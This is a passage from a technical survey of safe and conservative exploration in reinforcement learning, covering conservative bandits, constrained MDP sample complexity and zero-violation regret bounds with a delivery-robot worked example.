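with high probability. If missing reward counts as a cost, this is a limit on signed violation: the shortfalls (1 − α)R₀ − R(πⱼ) must never add up to more than zero. A good episode can pay for a bad one, provided the good one comes first.

The condition does not limit harm that the reward leaves out. If the delivery robot's baseline is cautious driving, every fast run easily satisfies the condition because it earns 0.9 instead of 0.3. Yet the expected cost of a fast run is twice the threshold. Conservative exploration would limit collisions only if they reduced the reward enough.

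A cost limit also changes which policy is best, lowering the robot's highest achievable reward from 0.9 to 0.5. The conservative condition doesn't change the best policy, because that policy earns at least as much as the baseline. It restricts only how the learner reaches that policy, so satisfying it sacrifices much less reward in long runs.

### Saving up for experiments

Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, formulated the problem for one-step bandits. In their example, a fictional company wants to try new designs for its website but must never fall more than 10% behind the revenue of the current one. Wu and colleagues track a budget, which is the total expected reward so far minus the required total. The condition holds as long as the budget isn't negative.

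With R₀ = 0.3 and α = 10%, the robot has to average at least 0.27 per episode. A cautious episode earns 0.30 and adds 0.03 to the budget. An exploratory episode that earns nothing subtracts 0.27, so nine cautious episodes offset one exploratory episode. After all ten, the robot has earned 2.7, exactly 90% of the 3.0 the baseline would have earned.

The simplest approach is to build up the whole budget at the start. BudgetFirst, the method that Wu and colleagues use for comparison, plays the baseline until the budget covers the largest loss that an ordinary bandit algorithm could incur in the rest of the run. That loss grows like √K, so the length of the baseline phase does too. Ignoring constants, the robot with K = 3,000 and δ = 0.05 would need a baseline phase of about 4,100 episodes, which is longer than the whole run.

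Their own algorithm, Conservative UCB, saves and spends in turn. UCB stands for upper confidence bound, and the ordinary UCB algorithm always picks the action with the highest upper bound on its reward. Conservative UCB finds the same action but checks the budget before taking it:

1. It adds up the lower confidence bounds on the rewards of all actions taken so far, using the known R₀ for the baseline.
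2. It adds the lower bound for the action that UCB proposes.
3. It subtracts the required total, (1 − α) · k · R₀.
4. If the result is at least zero, it takes the proposed action. Otherwise it plays the baseline.

Suppose the robot knows the reward for cautious driving but nothing about fast driving. With δ = 0.05 and the simpler of the paper's two confidence intervals, the lower bound for a fast run starts at 0, and the robot drives fast once in every ten episodes. If the observed average stays at 0.9, the lower bound remains at 0 for the first 33 fast runs and then begins to rise. After 308 cautious runs and 34 fast ones, the robot drives fast in every remaining episode. By being cautious, it gives up 308 × 0.6, or about 185, in reward, whether learning lasts 3,000 episodes or 300,000.

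In the worst case, ignoring logarithms, the regret of Conservative UCB is of order

√(AK) + A/(αR₀)

The first term is what UCB loses without any condition, and the second is the extra loss from being conservative. BudgetFirst's bound instead multiplies √(AK) by 1/(αR₀). The extra loss is even smaller if the baseline is close to the best action, because each episode spent on the baseline then loses little. It becomes prohibitive if α is as small as 1/K, since even using the baseline for the whole run would build up only enough allowance for about one experiment.

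Wu and colleagues show that the learner doesn't have to know R₀. It can calculate the required total reward from an upper estimate of R₀ and its own total from lower estimates, which raises a constant in the regret bound from 6 to 7. When rewards can change arbitrarily from round to round, the regret added by the constraint grows like 1/(αR₀)² in their analysis, and they leave open whether a better algorithm or proof could reduce it.

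Wu and colleagues tested Conservative UCB on a simulated problem with five actions, in which the baseline earned 0.5, the best action 0.6 and the other three 0.4. With α = 10%, its average regret eventually came close to that of UCB. Another algorithm, Unbalanced MOSS, had low regret but broke the condition in the early rounds, because it is designed to control only the total at the end. In the worst case, however, having to meet the condition only in the last round doesn't help much. Wu and colleagues proved a lower bound that applies even to learners with this looser condition, and it matches Conservative UCB's regret up to a logarithmic factor.

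### How much saving is unavoidable

*A Reduction-Based Framework for Conservative Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2021) gives a short argument that yields both upper and lower bounds for many settings. Let Δ₀ be the amount by which the best policy beats the baseline per episode, and let d = αR₀, the counterpart of the initial margin in a cost problem.

Take an ordinary learner that ignores the condition and whose regret after t episodes is at most C√t. The condition requires d + Δ₀ less per episode than the best policy earns. After t exploratory episodes, the learner is therefore behind the requirement by at most

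C√t − (d + Δ₀) · t

The amount the learner needs to have saved grows at first, peaks at C²/(4(d + Δ₀)), and then falls, because the learner improves while the allowance keeps accumulating. The peak doesn't depend on K.

In the five-action problem of Wu and colleagues, d is 0.05 and Δ₀ is 0.1. Suppose C = 3. After 100 exploratory episodes, the learner has lost at most 30 compared with the best action, but the condition allows a loss of only 15, so the learner may be 15 short. After 400 episodes, both figures are 60, so there is no shortfall. Savings of 15 are enough, and the learner can build them up by playing the baseline for 300 episodes, saving 0.05 in each. Each of these episodes adds 0.1 to the regret, for a total of 30.

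A learner can therefore play the baseline for a fixed number of episodes and then ignore the condition. This is BudgetFirst with a much shorter first phase, and Yang and colleagues prove that its regret has the best possible order. It requires knowing Δ₀, which a user who is still looking for the best policy usually won't know. When Δ₀ is unknown, they use a version that checks lower confidence bounds before each episode, as Conservative UCB does, and has a regret bound of the same order.

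The lower bound turns the argument round. The exploratory episodes of any conservative algorithm form an ordinary learning algorithm, and known results say that in some environment such an algorithm loses at least ξ√t, where ξ depends on the type of problem. The shortfall then reaches a peak of order ξ²/(d + Δ₀), and the learner has to cover it with reward saved on the baseline. Once K is large enough, the regret is therefore at least of order

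max{ξ√K, ξ²Δ₀/(d(d + Δ₀))}

The table shows the result in each setting, ignoring constants and logarithms. Here m is the number of features that describe an action or a state-action pair.

| Setting | Lower bound on regret | Upper bound from Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit with A actions | √(AK) + AΔ₀/(d(d + Δ₀)) | the same |
| Linear bandit | m√K + m²Δ₀/(d(d + Δ₀)) | the same |
| Episodes of H steps, S states | √(H³SAK) + H³SAΔ₀/(d(d + Δ₀)) | the same |
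| Episodes of H steps, linear features | √(m²H³K) + m²H³Δ₀/(d(d + Δ₀)) | √(m³H⁴K) + m³H⁴Δ₀/(d(d + Δ₀)) |

In 2016, Kazerouni and colleagues had extended conservative exploration to linear bandits, the one-step counterpart of linear CMDPs. The new lower bound showed that their algorithm already had the best possible order of regret. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020) presents another algorithm, CLUCB2, which matches the bound and outperformed earlier methods in several tests.

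The second term doesn't grow with K, so its average per episode falls to zero as K increases, but the total can still be large. Suppose a problem has 100 states, 10 actions and 20 steps per episode, the baseline earns a reward of 10 per episode, the best policy earns 11, and α = 10%. Then d and Δ₀ are both 1, and the term is about 4 million, ignoring constants. In the worst environment of this size, any conservative learner loses about as much reward as running the baseline for 4 million episodes would.

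### When actions change the state

In a bandit, playing the baseline always restores some of the budget, but it may not when actions have lasting effects. Suppose the robot runs continuously, without returning to the garage between episodes. An experimental policy may leave it in a distant district with an empty battery. If it then switches back to cautious driving, it may earn nothing for hours, while a robot that had been cautious all along would still be near its customers and delivering parcels.

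In *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues considered several ways to state the condition for such problems. The most direct is to compare the rewards the learner has received with those the baseline would have received. No learner can guarantee that it will meet this condition, because both sets of rewards depend on luck. Suppose a successful delivery earns 1 and a failed one earns 0. A robot that follows the best policy, driving fast, succeeds 90% of the time, but there is a 3% chance that its first delivery fails and the baseline's would have succeeded. The robot would then have already broken the condition. Allowing for luck would take extra slack of order √t after t steps.

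The obstacle is the randomness of the baseline's reward, which some bandit problems don't have. In the version by Wu and colleagues with arbitrarily changing rewards, the baseline gives a fixed, known reward and no action gives a negative one. The learner can add up the reward it has received and experiment only when the total would meet the requirement even if the experiment earned nothing. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* also applies the requirement to the reward actually received, and the reward its method gives up to be conservative doesn't grow with the length of the run.

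Another option is to compare long-run averages, but a policy's long-run average may differ greatly from what it earns over a short period from an unfavorable starting state. A third is to average over every way the learning process could have gone. The learner sees only one of these, and simulating the rest in an estimated model would take too much computation and produce errors that grow with time. Garcelon and colleagues chose the expected reward of the sequence of policies the learner has actually played, including each policy's effect on the state in which the next one starts.

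Their algorithm, CUCRL2, adds a check to UCRL2, an optimistic planner for problems without resets. At intervals, UCRL2 proposes the policy with the highest average reward in any environment that fits the data. CUCRL2 then works out how badly things could go:

1. It computes the lowest average reward that the proposed policy could have in any plausible environment.
2. It multiplies this by the time for which the policy might run, and does the same for each earlier policy with the estimate made at the time. For the baseline, it uses the known average.
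3. It subtracts an allowance for each switch, since the new policy may start in a bad state.
4. It compares the total with (1 − α) times the most that the baseline could have earned, and runs the proposed policy only if the total is at least as large.

UCRL2 determines when to stop a policy while the policy is running, so the time in step 2 isn't known beforehand. Garcelon and colleagues therefore limit each stretch to at most one time step longer than the one before. If the proposed policy might earn less than the requirement, the check uses the maximum time.

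CUCRL2 satisfies the condition with high probability, and its regret over T steps grows like √T, as UCRL2's does. But the bound on the time it spends on the baseline also grows like √T, whereas in bandits it stays nearly constant. The proof requires that every policy can eventually reach every state from every other, which rules out traps. The proof also uses the longest average time that any policy might take to get from one state to another, because a pessimistic estimate has to allow for slow routes. Garcelon and colleagues don't know whether these requirements are unavoidable.

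Resets make the problem much easier. If every episode begins in the same state, an experiment can't affect the next episode, and the condition is again the simple sum at the start of this section. For this case, Garcelon and colleagues adapted an episodic planner, UCB-VI, and showed that the number of baseline episodes grows only logarithmically with the length of the run. Yang and colleagues later reduced the regret that the condition adds by a factor of SH², where S is the number of states and H is the number of steps per episode. With 100 states and 20 steps, that factor is 40,000.

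In the main experiment, CUCRL2 managed a store with room for six items and random monthly demand. The baseline earned 0.565 per step on average and the best policy 0.603. Averaged over 100 runs of 70,000 steps, CUCRL2's regret first grew as fast as the baseline's. The algorithm then began to alternate between the baseline and new policies, and finally it behaved like UCRL2. CUCRL2 never broke the condition at any α tested, while UCRL2 often did in the first 15,000 steps, especially when α was small. To get better estimates of its budget, CUCRL2 re-evaluated all its past policies as data came in, but the proof of the regret bound doesn't cover this step.

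### A minimum for every episode

The condition allows very bad episodes once the learner has saved enough reward. After 900 cautious episodes, the robot has a budget of 27, enough for 100 episodes in a row that earn nothing. The protection also weakens as the learner succeeds. A robot that has driven fast for 3,000 episodes has saved 1,890 and could earn nothing for the next 7,000 without breaking the condition. This may be reasonable for a company with money in the bank, but it would not be in automated anaesthesia.

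Li, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints*, therefore require that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy used during the run has an expected reward of at least γ. This is a zero-violation requirement with the shortfall in reward as the cost. The margin is now d = R₀ − γ, and the learner can't use surplus reward from one episode to offset a shortfall in a later one.

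Their algorithm, StepMix, combines the baseline and an optimistic policy within an episode. The reward of each action is known, and only the transitions have to be learned. Before each episode, StepMix does the following:

1. It estimates the transition probabilities and computes an optimistic policy by working backwards from the last step. Its confidence intervals are narrow where the future reward hardly depends on the next state.
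2. It forms H + 1 candidate policies. Candidate h follows the baseline for the first h steps and the optimistic policy after that, so candidate H is the baseline and candidate 0 is the optimistic policy.
3. It computes a lower bound on the expected reward of each candidate and finds the smallest h for which this bound is at least γ.
4. If h is 0, it plays the optimistic policy. If no candidate passes, it plays the baseline.
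5. Otherwise it mixes candidates h and h − 1, which differ only in what they do at step h. It chooses the proportions so that the weighted average of their lower bounds is exactly γ.

A second algorithm, EpsMix, chooses at random before each episode whether to follow the baseline or the optimistic policy throughout, much as S-OPS does for costs. If the lower bounds are 0.30 for cautious driving and 0 for fast driving, and γ is 0.27, the robot may drive fast with probability 10%, the same share as one fast episode after every nine cautious ones. The requirement for each episode therefore doesn't slow the robot's first experiments, but it stops the robot from saving them up and doing many in a row. Li, Huang and colleagues give the example of a robot that mustn't damage itself while it learns to walk, but their guarantee is weaker because it covers only expected reward.

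The regret of StepMix is at most of order

√(H³SAK) + H³S²A + H³SAΔ₀ · (1/d² + S/d)

ignoring logarithms. The first term is the best possible even without a condition. As with the cumulative condition, the price is a fixed amount. The best policy earns Δ₀ + d more than the minimum, so once the learner's estimates are accurate enough, the minimum stops affecting its choices. Under a cost limit, the best policy often lies exactly at the threshold, and a pessimistic learner has to stay below it for the whole run.

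The extra terms match the lower bound of Yang and colleagues only in a limited sense, although Li, Huang and colleagues describe them as matching it up to a constant. The term with 1/d² is larger than the lower bound by a factor of 1 + Δ₀/d, which is 21 for the robot. In the example with 100 states, the fixed terms total about 1.6 billion, which is 400 times the lower bound. The √K term would overtake them only after some 320 billion episodes, so "near-optimal" applies to very long runs.

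When the baseline is not available as an explicit policy, StepMix can also learn one from records of past behaviour and then proceed as before. The theorem requires on the order of H⁵SA/d̄² recorded episodes, where d̄ is half the margin of the policy that produced them. This is about 13 billion episodes in the example with 100 states. In a simulated problem with five states, five actions and three steps, 5,000 or 8,000 recorded episodes were enough.

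In the same small problem with a given baseline, StepMix and EpsMix reached the best policy without a violation in ten trials, while an unconstrained algorithm fell below the minimum in early episodes. Li, Huang and colleagues also compared their algorithms with DOPE and OptPess-LP, using one minus the reward as the cost. DOPE left the baseline first but had much higher regret than StepMix and EpsMix, and OptPess-LP never left the baseline. The problem had only four states, two actions and three steps, so the results are weak evidence about larger problems.

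### Are these methods too cautious?

In March 2020, Efroni and colleagues wrote that conservative algorithms perform poorly in practice because they are "too conservative", referring to the time spent building a budget on the baseline. They offered no experiment to support this. Later lower bounds partly confirm the criticism, since they show that every conservative learner must spend this time in a hard environment. However, the upper bounds show that the time needed eventually stops growing. Whether a method is too cautious in practice therefore depends largely on how long the run is compared with the budget-building phase.

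A more serious limitation in 2020 was that conservative exploration algorithms for reinforcement learning needed a model of the whole environment to decide whether a policy was good enough. Daoudi, Formoso and colleagues (2023) removed this need in *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*. Off-policy evaluation uses runs of other policies to estimate what a new policy would earn. It weights each recorded run by its probability under the new policy divided by its average probability under the policies that produced the data. The unknown transition probabilities appear in both and cancel.

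Suppose the robot drove fast in 10% of its past episodes, and we want to estimate what it would earn by driving fast in 50%, without running the new policy. Fast runs earn 0.9 on average, and cautious runs earn 0.3. We count each recorded fast run 5 times and each cautious one 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, times. The weighted average is 0.1 × 5 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.56 × 0.3, or about 0.60, which is the right answer.

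COPTIMIST, the algorithm that uses this idea, caps the weights so that a few unusual runs can't dominate the estimate. It picks the policy with the highest upper confidence bound and plays it only if the lower bounds of all policies so far, including the new one, add up to at least (1 − α)kR₀. Under favourable assumptions, its regret grows like √K, and the regret from baseline episodes grows only logarithmically. The main assumption is that the policies overlap enough for runs of one to help evaluate another, which is often false in long episodes. If a new policy is five times as likely as the old ones to choose the recorded action at each of a run's 20 steps, that run's weight before capping is 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion.

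On a small grid, neither COPTIMIST nor the model-based algorithm of Garcelon and colleagues broke the condition, and the model-based one had lower regret. COPTIMIST also worked on a task with continuous states, in which a car must build up speed to climb a hill. There it never broke the condition and did almost as well as the version without it. However, α was 50%, and Daoudi and colleagues had limited the width of the confidence intervals because the theoretical ones were too conservative. The guarantee doesn't cover that change, so the experiment supports the method but also gives some support to Efroni and colleagues' argument.

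For neural networks, Daoudi and colleagues replaced the weights with a learned estimate of each policy's value, and measured its uncertainty by repeating the estimate on different samples of the data. In a pole-balancing task, the learner stayed close to the baseline at first and later reached the maximum reward. In two simulated walking and running tasks with α = 20%, it met the condition most of the time, but it had to aim for more than the required reward because the learned estimates were often too high. The researchers averaged the results over three runs and took the baselines from training runs they had stopped halfway. Those baselines already collected useful data, which made the conservative learner's task easier. The experiments show that caution needn't reduce performance much when the baseline is good, but this version of the method no longer has a proven guarantee.

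### Testing a new policy on old data

A user can also keep collecting data with the old policy and not run a new one until a statistical test shows that the new one is at least as good as the old one. The new policy then replaces the old one, and the user can collect data with it and repeat the process. Thomas and colleagues developed methods of this kind in 2015, and Laroche and colleagues followed in 2019 with safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB).

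Suppose the old policy drives fast in 5% of episodes and cautiously in the rest, and a delivery earns 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. If fast driving succeeded no more than 30% of the time, the chance of at least four successes in five fast runs would be at most about 3%. A user who sees at least four successes can therefore switch to fast driving with 95% confidence that it beats cautious driving. On average, 100 recorded episodes contain the five fast runs needed.

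But if the old policy never drives fast, nobody can learn from its records what fast driving earns, however many records there are. Garcelon and colleagues point out that these methods often need the baseline to explore a lot. Somebody has to decide that its occasional departures from normal practice are acceptable, and the budget and test in CUCRL2 are meant to handle that decision. A user who plans to replace the policy many times also needs a stricter test each time, to keep the total chance of error low.

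## What does safety during learning cost?

A learner that respects a cost constraint gives up reward, needs more episodes, or both. How much reward it gives up and how many more episodes it needs depend on the guarantee. A user may accept a final policy that slightly exceeds the cost threshold, insist on one that doesn't exceed it, or require every policy played during learning to be safe.

Theorists usually use sample complexity to measure what a guarantee about the final policy requires. Sample complexity is the number of episodes a learner needs before it can return a policy that, with high probability, earns within ε of the best safe policy. They usually use regret when the guarantee is safety in every episode, because the learner is already earning or losing reward while it learns.

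### When a small excess is allowed

Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, study two versions of the problem. Under relaxed feasibility, the returned policy π must satisfy

R(π) ≥ R(π⋆) − ε and C(π) ≤ τ + ε

Under strict feasibility, the second condition becomes C(π) ≤ τ.

Their algorithm achieves relaxed feasibility after about SAH³/ε² episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. With 100 states (S), 10 actions (A), 20 steps (H) and ε = 1, that is 8 million episodes. No learner can do better in general, even without a constraint, because the known lower bound for ordinary decision processes has the same form. The constraint therefore adds almost nothing to the number of episodes needed.

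Relaxed feasibility only requires estimating a policy's cost to within ε. This takes no extra data, because a learner that can predict where the policy leads well enough to estimate its reward to within ε can use the same data to estimate its cost to the same accuracy. Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, had already reached this conclusion for learners with a generative model, a simulator that returns a sample of the next state for any state and action. In their setting, having several constraints instead of one increases the number of samples needed by only a logarithmic factor.

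Older bounds for learners without a simulator were much higher. The regret bound of OptCMDP, the optimistic planner, implies about H⁴S²A/ε² episodes, or 16 billion in the example. Liu, Li and Yang lower the bound by a factor of HS by updating the model rarely. Their learner re-estimates transitions only when its visits to some combination of state, action and step have doubled, and then uses only the data collected since the last update. This lets the proof separate errors in the estimated transitions from errors in the predicted future reward. Earlier proofs had to assume that the two combined in the worst possible way.

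### When the final policy must be safe

Strict feasibility takes about SAH⁵/(ε²ρ²) episodes, which is H²/ρ² times as many as SAH³/ε². For H = 10 and a Slater margin of ρ = 1, that factor is 100. In the 20-step example with the same margin, the factor is 400, and the total rises from 8 million episodes to 3.2 billion.

The learner needs the extra episodes to estimate cost more precisely. Suppose one action has a reward of 1 and an expected cost of 0.20, which is exactly the threshold, and the only alternative has a reward of 0 and a cost of 0.10. The best policy always takes the first action. But if the learner can establish only that this action costs at most 0.21, it has to take the alternative with probability 1/11 to be sure of staying within 0.20. An uncertainty of 0.01 about cost therefore reduces the expected reward by about 0.09.

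In general, a learner that is uncertain about the cost by x can lose up to about Hx/ρ in reward. To keep this loss below ε, it must know the cost to within about ερ/H, whereas relaxed feasibility only required knowing it to within ε. Estimation errors shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the number of samples, so the extra precision takes (H/ρ)² times as much data.

Vaswani and colleagues prove that no cleverer method avoids this. They work with tasks that have no fixed end, in which a discount factor γ gives less weight to later rewards and 1/(1 − γ) plays the role of H. They construct a family of environments that differ from a reference environment in a single transition probability, one for each state and action. To return a near-optimal policy that is certainly safe, a learner must be able to detect every one of these differences, which takes at least about

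SA/((1 − γ)⁵ε²ρ²)

samples, even with a simulator. Liu, Li and Yang state that this translates into SAH⁵/(ε²ρ²) for episodes of H steps. The bound also covers learners without a simulator. Anyone who has a simulator can use it to generate whole episodes, so a learner that beat the bound by playing episodes would beat it with a simulator too. A factor of 1/ρ² appears again in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025), which proves a lower bound for strictly safe policies judged by their long-run average reward.

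The factor H²/ρ² describes the worst case, and many problems are easier. For the delivery robot, H/ρ is 10, but the correct Lagrange multiplier is 2. Lowering the robot's threshold by 0.01 therefore reduces its reward by 0.02, not 0.10, and strictness multiplies the data it needs by about 4 instead of 100. In their proof, Vaswani and colleagues first bound the lost reward in terms of the multiplier itself, then replace the multiplier with the largest value it could have.

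A user who can't collect the extra data can accept a lower reward instead. An algorithm for relaxed feasibility, run with a threshold of τ − ε, returns a policy that is safe at the real threshold τ. With ε = 0.01, the robot's policy would then be up to 0.03 below the best safe reward, instead of up to 0.01.

The algorithms for strict feasibility also take ρ as an input. Vaswani and colleagues show how a learner with a simulator can estimate ρ to within a factor of 2, using no more samples than the main task requires. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025) says that the margin is hard to estimate in practice but that any positive lower bound on it is enough. A looser bound only increases the number of samples needed.

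Neither guarantee makes the training episodes safe. In the simulator setting, there are no real episodes to protect. Liu, Li and Yang do let their learner act in the real environment, and they open their paper with collisions and damage during training, but they bound only the signed violation. Their learner uses optimistic cost estimates and aims for a threshold lowered by ρε/(2H). After K episodes, ignoring constants and smaller terms, its signed violation is at most

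√(SAH³K) − K · ρε/(2H)

The first term is the excess caused by underestimated costs. The second is the slack from aiming below the cost limit, and it overtakes the first after about 4SAH⁵/(ε²ρ²) episodes. The bound for strict feasibility comes from this number. In the example, the bound allows the total excess cost to reach about 80 million before the slack starts to reduce it. The returned policy is a mixture of all the policies played, including the unsafe ones, and it is safe only on average over the policies in the mixture.

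### When every episode must be safe

The table compares regret bounds for an optimistic planner and four algorithms with zero violation, ignoring constants and logarithms. The figures come from Yu and colleagues and from Zuo and Stradi's *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2026). The third column shows only how the fixed part of the regret depends on the margins, for margins of at most 1.

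| Algorithm | Regret that grows with K | Fixed regret | Positive violation | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OptCMDP | H²S√(AK) | no margin involved | H²S√(AK) | stable averages |
| OptPess-LP | H³S√(SAK)/d | 1/d² | 0 | stable averages |
| DOPE+ | H^2.5 · S√(AK)/d | 1/d² | 0 | stable averages |
| S-OPS | H³S√(AK)/d | 1/d | 0 | may change arbitrarily |
| MA-OPS | H³S√(AK)/ρ | 1/(dρ) | 0 | may change arbitrarily |

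Without any constraint, regret must grow at least like H^1.5 · √(SAK). Yu and colleagues note that the DOPE+ regret bound is within a factor of √S of this minimum when the initial margin d is a fixed share of H. Safety therefore adds little to the bound when the baseline leaves a large margin, but reducing d from 1 to 0.01 multiplies the part of the bound that grows with K by 100.

Comparing upper bounds can mislead, though. The bound for DOPE+ is √H/d times the bound for OptCMDP, so with H = 20 steps and a margin d above 4.5, DOPE+, the safe algorithm, has the smaller bound. This means that at least one of the two bounds is loose, not that DOPE+ would earn more reward.

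The delivery robot gives a more direct comparison. When it switches between its two driving modes, each extra unit of expected cost brings 2 more units of reward, so an algorithm's regret is −2 times its signed violation. Over 300,000 episodes, OptCMDP exceeds the threshold by a total of about 3,900, so it earns about 7,800 more than the best safe policy. Under the same assumptions, OptPess-LP makes about 57,000 fast runs and earns roughly 26,000 less than the best safe policy, or 17% of the 150,000 available. About 6,100 of that loss comes from the baseline phase, and the rest from cautious driving afterwards.

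### Searching for a better baseline

A user's baseline may be barely safe even when much safer policies exist. Suppose the robot starts with a driving mode whose expected cost is 0.19, and the cautious mode, whose expected cost is 0.10, is available but untested. The initial margin d is then 0.01, while the Slater margin ρ is 0.10. With this baseline, S-OPS can at first try something new in only one episode out of 81.

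Zuo and Stradi begin by showing that S-OPS is better than its authors had proved. The original regret bound grew like 1/d² for small margins, and the new one grows like 1/d. The earlier proof assumed that the new policy always ran as rarely as it ever could. The new proof uses the mixing rule itself. If w is the upper bound on the new policy's cost, and the learner plays the baseline with probability q, then

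q · d ≤ (1 − q) · (w − τ)

Heavy use of the baseline therefore requires the estimated excess w − τ, weighted by the probability 1 − q of running the new policy, to be large. Each run of the new policy provides data that reduce the estimated excess. The weighted excesses sum to order √K, and dividing by d gives the bound.

Their own algorithm, MA-OPS, removes d from the growing part altogether. It first looks for a safer baseline and then hands over to S-OPS. The search repeats these steps:

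1. It finds the policy with the largest margin in the most favourable environment that fits the data. This margin is an optimistic estimate of ρ.
2. If d is at least half the estimate, it keeps the original baseline and stops.
3. Otherwise, it computes a pessimistic margin for the new policy, using the highest plausible costs and the least favourable plausible transitions. If this margin is at least half the optimistic estimate, it adopts the new policy as its baseline and stops.
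4. If neither test succeeds, it mixes the new policy with the original baseline by the same rule as S-OPS. It continues until the coin flip has selected the new policy once, and then updates its estimates.

With high probability, the optimistic estimate never falls below ρ, so either way the search ends with a margin of at least ρ/2. Every mixture used during the search is safe in expected cost. For the robot, a baseline with a proven margin of 0.05 would raise the initial share of new policies from one in 81 to one in 17.

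If one considers only the margins, the search takes about 1/(dρ) episodes. Estimating a margin to within a fraction of ρ takes about 1/ρ² exploratory runs, and the average wait per run is at most (w − τ)/d baseline episodes. Because w falls as data accumulate, the excesses w − τ add up to only about √n over n exploratory runs. At the end of the search, √n is about 1/ρ, so the waits add up to about 1/(dρ) baseline episodes, compared with 1/(dρ²) if each run required a wait of 1/d. With d = 0.01 and ρ = 0.10, the search takes about 100 exploratory runs and 1,000 baseline episodes, ignoring constants.

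The full bound on the search grows quickly with the size of the problem. It is of order H⁴S²A/(dρ), or 16 billion episodes for 100 states, 10 actions, 20 steps and margins of 1. Even when average rewards are stable, MA-OPS isn't always the better choice, because the growing part of its bound is smaller than that of DOPE+ only if ρ/d exceeds √H, or about 4.5 for 20 steps. Like S-OPS, it also relies on the user's figure for the baseline's cost, although an upper limit on that cost is enough.

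### Why safe learners cannot avoid the loss

Zuo and Stradi prove that any learner with zero violation can be made to suffer regret of order

√K/ρ + 1/(dρ)

This matches the bound for MA-OPS in K, d and ρ, up to logarithmic factors. Each term comes from a pair of one-step environments that a safe learner has trouble telling apart. Both pairs have a threshold of 0.5 and three actions, including the known baseline. The tables here convert the proof's losses into rewards.

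For the term √K/ρ, one action sits at the threshold or just above it:

| | Baseline | Action 1 | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Cost if action 1 is unsafe | 0.5 − d | 0.5 + x | 0.5 − ρ |
| Cost if action 1 is safe | 0.5 − d | 0.5 | 0.5 − ρ |

Here x = 1/(8√K). If action 1 is unsafe, the learner has to choose one of the other actions with probability at least x/(x + ρ) in every episode, using action 2 to offset the excess cost. If action 1 is safe, the learner does best by always choosing it. But distinguishing a cost of 0.5 from 0.5 + x takes on the order of 1/x² = 64K observations, and the run has only K episodes. A learner that must be safe in both environments therefore keeps choosing other actions some of the time, even when action 1 is safe.

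With K = 10,000 and ρ = 0.10, x is 0.00125 and the learner must avoid action 1 in about 1.2% of episodes. It loses 0.5 in each of these episodes, or about 62 in total. The proof guarantees a loss of at least √K/(32ρ), about 31 here, with probability close to 3/4.

A learner that always took action 1 would have no regret when the action is safe, and a total violation of Kx = √K/8, or 12.5, when it isn't. OptCMDP makes the same trade-off. Stradi and colleagues had shown that if a learner's violation grows more slowly than √K, its regret must depend on ρ. An optimistic planner avoids this dependence by allowing violation of order √K.

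For the term 1/(dρ), the costs of two rewarding actions are swapped:

| | Baseline | Action 1 | Action 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Cost if action 1 is safe | 0.5 − d | 0.5 − ρ | 0.5 + 2ρ |
| Cost if action 2 is safe | 0.5 − d | 0.5 + 2ρ | 0.5 − ρ |

One action is safe and earns the full reward, but the learner doesn't know which. Let p be the total probability it gives to actions 1 and 2. Its expected costs in the two environments add up to

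1 − 2d + (ρ + 2d) · p

Safety in both requires this sum to be at most 1, so p can't exceed 2d/(ρ + 2d). With d = 0.01 and ρ = 0.10, the limit is 1/6, so the learner plays the baseline in at least five out of six episodes and earns and learns nothing in them.

The two possible costs of each action differ by 3ρ, so the learner needs on the order of 1/ρ² observations to tell the environments apart. When d is small, each observation takes about ρ/(2d) episodes, so the total is on the order of 1/(dρ) episodes. In the numerical example, the learner must distinguish a cost of 0.40 from a cost of 0.70. A sequential test with 5% error rates needs about 14 observations on average. Collecting them takes about 84 episodes and loses about 70 in reward.

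In each pair, the two environments have the same fixed rewards and differ only in the costs of actions 1 and 2. The lower bound therefore applies to learners facing stable or random rewards, such as OptPess-LP and DOPE+, as well as to those facing rewards that change arbitrarily. Even knowing every reward in advance wouldn't prevent the loss. Safety also doesn't require the 1/d in the growing part of the bound for DOPE+, since MA-OPS replaces it with 1/ρ.

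Ignoring constants, the two terms are equal when √K = 1/d, whatever the value of ρ. For d = 0.01, the fixed term 1/(dρ) is larger until about K = 10,000, and the growing term is larger after that. The losses in the worked examples also happen to be close at that point, at about 70 and 62. The theorem doesn't establish this because its constants are too small. For d = 0.01 and ρ = 0.10, its proven minimum for the second pair is 1/(1,152dρ), less than one unit of reward.

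The theorem assumes that ρ is at most 1/8 and that K is at least 1/(dρ). Its environments have one step and three actions, so it does not show how the loss of reward from safety must grow with H, S or A. It does confirm that a limit on cost, unlike the conditions in conservative exploration, can reduce reward throughout the run.

### Converting regret into episodes

A regret bound also yields a sample complexity. If every policy played is safe, their mixture is safe as well, and its reward falls short of the best by the regret divided by K. For MA-OPS, looking only at the margins and ε, this shortfall drops to ε after about

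1/(ε²ρ²) + 1/(εdρ)

episodes. Strict feasibility alone already costs 1/(ε²ρ²). Safety during learning adds the second term, which is the larger one only if ε exceeds d/ρ. With d = 0.01 and ρ = 0.10, a user who wants an error well below 0.1 and a strictly safe final policy pays little extra for safe training, as far as the margins are concerned.

The results depend on the number of states. The last column of the table below is for 100 states, 10 actions, 20 steps, ε = 1 and margins of 1.

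| Guarantee | Order of episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Final policy exceeds τ by at most ε | SAH³/ε² | 8 million |
| Final policy is safe | SAH⁵/(ε²ρ²) | 3.2 billion |
| Every policy is safe (DOPE+) | S²AH⁵/(ε²d²) + S³AH⁵/(εd²) | 32 trillion |

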